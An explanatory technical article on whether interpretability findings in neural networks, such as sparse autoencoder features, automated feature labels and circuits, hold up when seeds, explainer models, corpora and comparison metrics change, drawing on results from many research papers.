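# Reproducibility of interpretability findings when explainer models, dictionaries and software change

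## What an interpretability finding depends on

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Their findings are statements such as "this feature detects legal citations" or "these components work out which year comes later". Researchers often train another network to split the internal signals into simpler parts, then use language models to describe those parts. A finding therefore depends on these tools as well as on the network, and a team that repeats the work with different tools may get a different result even if the network hasn't changed.

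### Activations and neurons

The *subject model* is the network under study. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and test the network's response to any input.

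Finding out what the numbers mean is much harder. Each neuron supplies one entry of an activation vector, and the obvious approach of interpreting each neuron separately is difficult because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

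One suspected cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. This can work because most features are absent from most text, so few interfere at once.

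Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two situations.

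### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the meaningful units are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that they train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, and the multiplication measures how strongly $x$ points along it. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The result is $z$, a list with one entry per *feature*. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each active feature's value by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. Each feature therefore has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction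 that it adds to the reconstruction. The set of features in one trained autoencoder is a *dictionary*. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations.

The older training recipe uses ReLU for $\sigma$, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

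The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all the feature activations, multiplied by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty switches off features that contribute little, but it also weakens the ones that should be on. Suppose only one feature is active, its decoder direction has length one, and its correct strength is $a$. If its activation is $z$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the feature is too weak by $\lambda/2$.

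*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with TopK, a function that keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, instead of trying values of $\lambda$ until the L1 penalty gives the desired number.

Neither loss contains a term for whether a person can understand the features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure worth studying. The training recipe also affects how many features are dead, meaning that they have stopped firing altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% could be dead without countermeasures, while their largest dictionary, trained with countermeasures, had 7%. The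 loss also has many local optima, so the result of training depends on the *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in seed shared just 30% of their features.

### From a trained dictionary to a published label

A new dictionary consists of unnamed columns of numbers, and it may have millions of them, too many for people to examine. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the usual solution, using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Most of the explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version for dictionary features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features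 in Large Language Models* (2024). The process is easy to follow with one of their examples, a feature that fires on the American football term "tight end".

Once researchers have a dictionary, they collect text on which its features fire. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a web-text collection, through the subject model in pieces of 256 tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on this text and about 30% fired too rarely to reach 200 examples. With the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, the figures fell to 1% and 15%. Whether a feature had any examples to describe therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice of text. They also discarded activations on each text's opening marker, because they had learned through personal communication that the dictionaries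 had not been trained on it.

A language model, the *explainer*, then receives 32-token passages in which the tokens that the feature fires on are marked, along with the strength of each firing. It writes a *label* for the feature, such as "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The label depends on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often gives concise, specific labels that miss much of what the feature responds to. Using examples from the whole range of strengths gives labels that cover more but can be too broad to mean much. Short passages also make it hard to identify features that fire in complex patterns.

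Finally, a *scorer*, also a language model, tests the label by using it to predict where the feature fires. It might get a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and another about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, and should predict that the feature fires only on the first. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations. A low score can mean that the feature has no simple meaning, the label is bad, the scorer is weak, or the test passages are unusual.

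All of the following can change while the subject model stays exactly as it was:

| Step | Choices |
|---|---|
| Read the activations | layer, length of text, tokens to leave out, scaling of the numbers, software version |
| Train the dictionary | seed, training text and its amount, number of features, ReLU or TopK, value of $\lambda$ or $k$, treatment of dead features |
| Collect examples | corpus, amount of text, *draw* (one random selection of examples), length of passage |
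| Write the label | explainer, prompt, number and strength of the examples |
| Test the label | scorer, prompt, scoring rule, exact wording of the label, choice of non-firing passages |

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the wording of the label for two subject models. On every score they tried, these four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of sparse autoencoder did, although researchers often use such scores to decide which type is better.

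A *circuit* is a subset of the subject model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. To find one, researchers typically run the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, copy one component's activation from the altered run into the original, and measure how much the output changes. They average the effect over many prompts and keep the components with the largest effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that the resulting circuit is a statistical estimate, because it depends on the prompts, the alteration, the averaging and the cut-off as well as on the model.

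### Four questions about a result

A team that sets out to check a label or a circuit could be asking any of these:

1. Does the same code, on the same data, give the same output?
2. Does a new sample give the same result?
3. Does a different but equally reasonable method give it?
4. Is the result true of the model?

Technical terms exist for some of this, but papers define them differently, so the plain questions are safer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) calls a result reproducible if it holds with the same data and analysis, replicable if it holds with different data, robust if it holds with a different analysis, and generalisable if it holds when both differ. *Stability is Stable* (2023) takes its definitions from the US National Academies and the computing society ACM, and under these "replicability" allows both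 to differ. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) also found authors using the same terms for different concepts.

Getting the same output from the same code requires knowing every setting, and papers often leave some out. Pineau and colleagues cite Raff's 2019 survey of 255 machine learning papers, in which reproduction succeeded for 85% of results when the original authors helped and for 4% when they did not reply. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help. Getting the same output also proves fairly little, since rerunning faulty code reproduces the fault.

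New samples and new methods are harder tests. For a label, a new sample could be a different set of passages, and a new method could be a different explainer. For a circuit, the sample could be new prompts, and the method could be a different way of altering those prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible analysis choices and concludes that the evidence for circuits does not hold up when those choices change.

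These checks all concern *reliability*, which is whether a measurement gives the same answer when repeated. *Validity* is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and so whether the result is true of the model. Van der Ben and colleagues test only reliability, which they regard as a precondition for any claim of validity. Reliability is not enough to establish validity, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

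*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, on the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did far better than random guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Another team could repeat the original measurement and get the same accuracy, but that accuracy would still be poor evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

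A label can predict when a neuron fires without identifying what the neuron does. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its firing very well in either case.

### Noise and non-identifiability

Two teams may get different results because each measured a limited sample, and samples differ. More data reduces this noise. If a team averages a label's score over $n$ independent passages, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many passages halves it. With enough passages, the two teams' averages converge.

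More data does not help if several incompatible answers fit equally well. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A model receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays right. The circuit with only $A$ passes, as do the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both. There are only two possible inputs, so repeating the test cannot break the tie. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components, but $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, so no fair rule can choose between the other two.

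A different kind of experiment can distinguish between the tied circuits. If $A$ is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the real model outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both components. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. When none has, the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

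Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how large such sets can get. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem.

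These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they add that someone would have to show why the problem disappears with size. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any of the tied explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or steer the model, but uniqueness matters much more if the claim is that the model works in one particular way.

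Real disagreements can mix the two causes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the seemingly random differences between dictionaries trained with different seeds. They trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, and the features that failed to reappear from one run to the next still lay in much the same region of activation space. The runs had divided that region along different directions. Training more dictionaries would locate the region more precisely, but would not by itself show which set of directions, if any, the model uses.

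## How agreement between two results is measured

A researcher who reports that two dictionaries share 30% of their features needs a rule for when two features count as the same. Researchers use several such rules, which can give different percentages for the same pair of dictionaries. Comparing label scores requires other statistics, because the comparison is between two scores for the same feature.

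### Features have no order

The numbering of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled copy of a sparse autoencoder. Reordering the rows of the encoder matrix and the columns of the decoder matrix in the same way renumbers the features but doesn't change the autoencoder's output. Comparing features with the same number would suggest that the original and its copy have almost nothing in common.

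A feature's scale can also be arbitrary. With ReLU, doubling a feature's encoder row and bias while halving its decoder column leaves its contribution unchanged. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treat two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering and rescaling the decoder columns of one gives the other. The standard training recipe removes this freedom of scale by keeping every decoder column at length one.

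To ignore scale, researchers compare directions by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most measures use it to compare decoder directions.

### Two ways to pair features

The simplest approach is nearest-neighbour matching. For each feature $a_i$ in dictionary A, the researcher finds the most similar feature in dictionary B and records the *maximum cosine similarity*:

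$$m_i = \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Several features in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B. One-to-one matching forbids this. It gives every feature in A a different partner $\pi(i)$ in B, and chooses the partners so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possibility, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. For dictionaries of 65,536 features, Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor.

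A small example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose each dictionary has three features, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 with B1 (similarity 0.95), A2 with B2 (0.72) and A3 also with B2 (0.74). The mean similarity is 0.80, and all three A features count as shared if the criterion is a similarity of at least 0.7.

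One-to-one matching can use B2 only once. If A2 is matched to B2, A3 must be matched to B3, and the total is 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.40 = 2.07. If A3 is matched to B2, A2 must be matched to B3, and the total is 0.95 + 0.68 + 0.74 = 2.37. The method uses the matching with the higher total, which has a mean score of 0.79. Only two of the three features count as shared. A2 does not, because A3 is slightly closer to B2 and A2's score with B3, 0.68, is just below the cut-off.

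Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which dictionary it starts from. When it starts from B, the best similarities are 0.95, 0.74 and 0.68, so two of the three features count as shared instead of all three. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) deals with this by making the mean symmetric across the two dictionaries.

The choice between one-to-one matching and nearest neighbours matters much less on real dictionaries than in this example. Gerasimov and colleagues divided the number of features matched by both methods by the number matched by either, and got 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of features with a close counterpart hardly changed between methods. They still prefer one-to-one matching, because it can't match several features to the same counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours, which take much less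 computation and make it easy to study one feature at a time.

### From pairs to a single number

The most common summary is the share of features whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so two features can count as shared without being nearly identical. Some evidence supports this threshold. When Paulo and Belrose plotted the similarities of matched features, they saw one group with close counterparts and another that the algorithm had paired with fairly unrelated features.

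Their own rule is stricter than a single threshold. They match features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and call a feature shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that getting the same partner twice is not enough. One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, so both matchings can pick the same one even when it is only moderately similar.

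Two papers that both report "the share above 0.7" may have counted different things or divided by different totals. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a feature as alive only if its own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. If a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 200 are dead and 400 are shared, the overlap is 40% of all features but 50% of the live ones.

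Song and colleagues avoid the threshold by averaging the similarities after one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries of $n$ features each, their *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC) is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

In the three-feature example, the score is 0.79. With more than two runs, the score is averaged over all pairs, and two or three runs gave a stable estimate. Because the score uses the absolute value, opposite directions count as a perfect match. This simplifies the mathematics but is questionable for a dictionary whose activations are never negative, because its features can add their directions but not subtract them.

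To test whether PW-MCC is useful, Song and colleagues built artificial data from known features and compared the learned dictionaries with those features and with one another. When the dictionary had as many features as the data, PW-MCC followed the similarity to the true features throughout training. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, similarity to the true features was 0.95 but PW-MCC was 0.77. A dictionary with more features than the data can have several good matches for one true feature, and different runs settled on different matches. Two dictionaries can therefore both match the true features well and still have a low PW-MCC.

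They also checked whether similar directions received similar labels. For a dictionary trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, they had one language model label matched features and another rate the labels' similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and the least similar pairs, with cosines below about 0.11, averaged 1.71. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

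An average over features can hide a lot. If 75% of features have a counterpart in a second run, then perhaps three quarters of them always reappear, or perhaps every feature reappears three times out of four. Two runs can't distinguish these cases. Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 dictionaries to estimate a *reappearance probability* for each feature. They took one dictionary as the anchor and counted the other runs in which a feature had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7:

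$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs containing a match for feature } i}{\text{number of other runs}}$$

They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, this means at least 91 matches or at most 4. Most features had values near 0 or 1, so the average of about 0.75 described few of them. The drawback is that the method needs many training runs. With one other run, $\hat{p}_i$ can only be 0 or 1, and even with 95 the standard error for a feature that reappears half the time is about 0.05.

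### What random dictionaries would score

Two unrelated dictionaries can have a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.3 by chance. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions usually have a cosine within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero, but nearest-neighbour matching keeps the largest of thousands of these cosines, which is well above zero. For two random dictionaries of 16,384 features, a rough calculation gives a mean maximum of 0.14 in 768 dimensions and 0.34 in 128 dimensions.

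In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the baseline similarity between random dictionaries from the statistics of the largest of many random values. The predictions were within 0.03% of the scores measured for random dictionaries in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu also trained dictionaries on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, and their similarity levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30.

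Ratios of a similarity score to its baseline are hard to compare across models because similarity can't exceed 1. The highest possible ratio is about 3.3 with a baseline of 0.30 and about 7 with a baseline of 0.14. Giving both the raw score and the baseline is more informative than giving only their ratio.

Each measure also needs its own baseline. One-to-one matching gives random dictionaries a lower score than nearest-neighbour matching, because features with the same nearest neighbour can't all be matched to it. The share of features with a cosine similarity above 0.7 needs almost no correction in 128 or more dimensions, because random directions are almost never that similar.

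*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score random dictionaries get on the same measure. In experiments with limited computing power and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. A team that watched only reconstruction error could have stopped training and started labelling features whose directions a second seed would match hardly better than chance. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in what the features responded to and in their effects improved more slowly.

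Liu found the same order of events in the arithmetic model. Reconstruction error stopped falling by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but decoder similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference dictionary at 5 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, though, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features will reappear.

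A score above the random baseline isn't enough to establish reproducibility either. When Liu restarted dead features during training, similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without restarts. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to anything the dictionaries had learned. Someone who measured only at epoch 10 would have found similarity far above chance and wrongly reported excellent reproducibility.

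Comparing every pair among five runs gives ten agreement scores, but each run contributes to four of them, so one odd run affects four scores. Treating the ten scores as independent makes their average look more certain than it is, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* treats them as dependent.

Random baselines are also useful for other scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with ones whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower on a test of how well a dictionary's five most useful features identify a concept.

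### What decoder similarity misses

Two features with a decoder cosine of 1 add the same direction, but they could fire on entirely different inputs because firing depends on the encoder.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether features with matching decoder directions have the same effect when removed from vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector for each patch. Li copied trained dictionaries, keeping every decoder direction in place but moving the encoder rows to other features. Every feature therefore had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1. Li then removed the contributions of a feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the vision encoder's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the change from removing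 the original feature. None of the 640 pairs passed.

Pairs from independently trained dictionaries did better, with 12% to 70% passing, depending on the vision encoder, its layer and the dictionary size. Some pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, including 208 of 512 such pairs in the setting with the lowest pass rate. When Li shuffled the partners among trained features, none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed, so passing by chance is very rare.

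The reasons for failure are easier to see at the layer where the dictionaries were trained. Suppose the first feature has strength $z_t$ at image position $t$ and its partner has strength $z'_t$. Each adds its strength times a direction of length one, so the squared distance between their contributions is $z_t^2 + z_t'^2 - 2c\,z_t z'_t$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Adding this up over all positions and dividing by the sum of $z_t^2$ gives Li's layer error:

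$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, which is high if the features fire in the same places and in similar proportions. $r$ is the ratio of the overall size of the partner's strengths to that of the first feature's. If the decoder cosine $c$ is 0.95, $r$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.95, the error is about 0.20. If $\rho$ falls to 0.6 and the other two values stay the same, the error rises to 0.86.

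The formula also shows that the usual cut-off, a decoder cosine of 0.7, is lenient. For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the features fire in exactly the same places. An error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Features that count as shared under the 0.7 rule may therefore be too different to substitute for each other in an experiment.

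Li compared two ways of predicting which pairs would pass the full test. Predictions based on encoder and decoder cosines were wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while those based on the layer error were wrong for 23 to 34. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it was still more accurate on new images and new features. The cosines did fairly well because the encoder direction carries much of the information about when a feature fires. Measuring the effect on the output remains the strongest test, because one pair agreed closely at the layer but had clearly different effects on the output, including on new images.

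These results come from vision encoders, and language models could have different pass rates. But in any sparse autoencoder, features can match in direction without matching in when they fire. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which studies a model of hospital patients, measures both decoder cosine and whether matched features fire at the same times in the same patients, and compares the results with those for randomly chosen partners. Comparing firing requires running both dictionaries on the same data, and features that rarely fire need a great deal of it.

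### Repeated scores and rankings

Checking a label's score is simpler in one respect, because there is nothing to match. The researcher keeps the feature and repeats the scoring with, say, a new draw of passages. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which van der Ben and colleagues use for this, compares the variation between features with the variation between repeated scores of the same feature:

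$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The ICC is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time, and 0 if the features differ only through noise. Estimates from real data can be slightly negative when the features' averages happen to vary less than expected from noise alone.

A low ICC can mean that the scores are very noisy, but it can also mean that the features differ little from one another. The following cases all have the same noise:

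| Standard deviation between features | Standard deviation within a feature | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In every row, a feature's score typically changes by the same amount when it is measured again, but the spread of scores between features differs. A team could narrow that spread, and so lower the intraclass correlation (ICC), by studying only features with good labels. An ICC of 0.14 would make the scores useless for ranking those features, but the average over all of them could still be reliable. Reporting the standard deviation within a feature alongside the ICC shows whether a low ICC comes from noisy scores or from features that score alike.

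The ICC also has several versions. Van der Ben and colleagues use ICC(1,1) for draws, because each draw is a new random sample that doesn't correspond to any particular draw for another feature. For corpora, explainers and paraphrases they use ICC(2,1), which accounts for every feature going through the same set of conditions. They describe those conditions as fixed, but ICC(2,1) usually refers to conditions sampled at random, and the fixed version is usually called ICC(3,1). If one explainer's labels score exactly 0.1 lower than another's for every feature, ICC(3,1) would be 1 because it excludes constant gaps, while ICC(2,1) would be lower because it includes them as disagreement.

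Researchers often care only about the features at the top of the list, because those are the ones they go on to study. *Top-k Jaccard overlap* compares the $k$ highest-scoring features from two runs of the scoring, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

Suppose two draws each give a top 10 from the same 250 features, and 5 features are in both. Together the lists contain 15 different features, so the overlap is 5/15, or about 0.33. Two random lists would have $10 \times 10/250 = 0.4$ features in common on average. Putting that into the formula gives a chance level of

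$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N - k} = \frac{10}{490} \approx 0.02$$

where $N$ is the total number of features. Dividing the observed overlap by the chance level gives the *lift*, which here is about 16.

A lift of 16 sounds more impressive than half a list in common, but for two top 10s out of 250 features they describe the same overlap. Small overlaps can also produce high lifts. If the two lists share a single feature, the overlap is 1/19 and the lift is 2.6, which is above the minimum of 2 that van der Ben and colleagues suggest. Yet two random top 10s share at least one feature about a third of the time. Averaging over many pairs of draws reduces the effect of these chance matches. The maximum lift also depends on the length of the list. It is 49 for the top 10 of 250 features but only 9 for the top 50, so lifts for different list lengths are not directly comparable. The number of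 features in common is worth reporting too.

Two results can have a high ICC but a low top-k overlap. If 40 of 250 features have almost the same high score and the other 210 score much lower, the ICC over all 250 is high, but small amounts of noise can change most of the top 10.

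## What changes when a dictionary is trained again

A simple way to check a dictionary is to train it again on the same activations with a different seed and see what share of the features reappear. Published figures range from 30% to over 90%, partly because some kinds of dictionary are more repeatable than others and partly because researchers have measured different things.

### Same data, different starting weights

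Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The activations came from 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text. Every run used the same data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. Other seed experiments change more than the starting weights. In Li's work on vision encoders, the seed also sets the order of the dictionary's training data, so either the weights or the order could cause a difference between runs.

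Two of the Pythia runs shared 42% of their features, counting a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed. The overlap was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, Paulo and Belrose wrote that the 42% could mean that close to 60% of features depend on the seed. But a feature missing from one other run may turn up in a third. When they compared nine runs, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

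That is still far more than the roughly 1% ($0.58^8$) that would be missing from all eight other runs if every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each. Some features must therefore be much more likely to reappear than others. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline from run to run better than one that falls to zero. They conclude that some features would never have a counterpart in a small number of runs.

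They then varied the training settings. Larger dictionaries and those with a higher $k$ overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was almost constant across Pythia's middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, dictionaries trained on MLP outputs overlapped more than those trained on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but on Pythia they did not.

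Overlap also depended on architecture. On GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. So did Gated dictionaries, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

The drop from 42% on Pythia to 30% on Llama is harder to interpret because the subject model, the training text and the dictionary size all changed.

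A larger retrained dictionary can also contain features that the first one had no room for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Where this feature fired, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary had missed information in the activations, not just divided up the same information differently.

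### Unmatched features can have good labels

If the features that do not reappear after retraining were all meaningless, researchers could filter them out by their label scores. To test this, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for every feature in two of the Pythia dictionaries. The scorer judged 100 passages on which each feature fired and 100 on which it did not. The labels scored 0.72 on average, while guessing would score about 0.5.

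Features that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. For example, one feature labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague label about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. Another feature, for common words in formal and legal language, scored 0.91, while the feature matched to it had a cosine similarity of 0.27 with it and scored 0.46.

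Paulo and Belrose selected these pairs for having a high score in one run and a low score in the other, so they are not typical. The pairs still show that a single run can miss a feature that is easy to describe. A team can therefore find a feature, label it accurately and get a good score without any warning that a second run would not contain it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Feature labels could still score highly, although hardly any features reappeared reliably from run to run. A high label score therefore doesn't show that a feature will reappear, and checking that requires training the dictionary again.

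### Features that nearly always or almost never return

Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 runs to compare the features that reappear across runs with those that don't. Their dictionaries had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and were trained on GPT-2's residual stream activations over a billion tokens. Every run used the same data order, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

About 52% of features were stable, meaning they were found again in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they were found again in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must have been found again in about 60% of the other runs on average, since the mean for all features was about 75%. Comparing stable with unstable features gives the clearest contrast, but it leaves out this middle group.

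Unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Song and colleagues found the same tendency on Pythia-160M. In their TopK dictionaries, the 127 rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners in another run, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features had counterparts in every other run and the rarest had none, but many unmatched features fired more often than the average feature that matched in every run.

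Rare features could be as important as common ones when they fire. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from the reconstruction and measured the damage. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency. This more than compensated, because the firing rates of four unstable features, at 0.18% of tokens each, total 0.72%, compared with 0.44% for one stable feature.

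Removing unstable features barely changed the *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Removing far fewer stable features caused a much larger drop. When the altered reconstruction was put back into GPT-2, removing even a large number of unstable features made the model only modestly worse at predicting the next token, while removing stable ones did much more harm. The results were averages over ten random selections of features for each group size.

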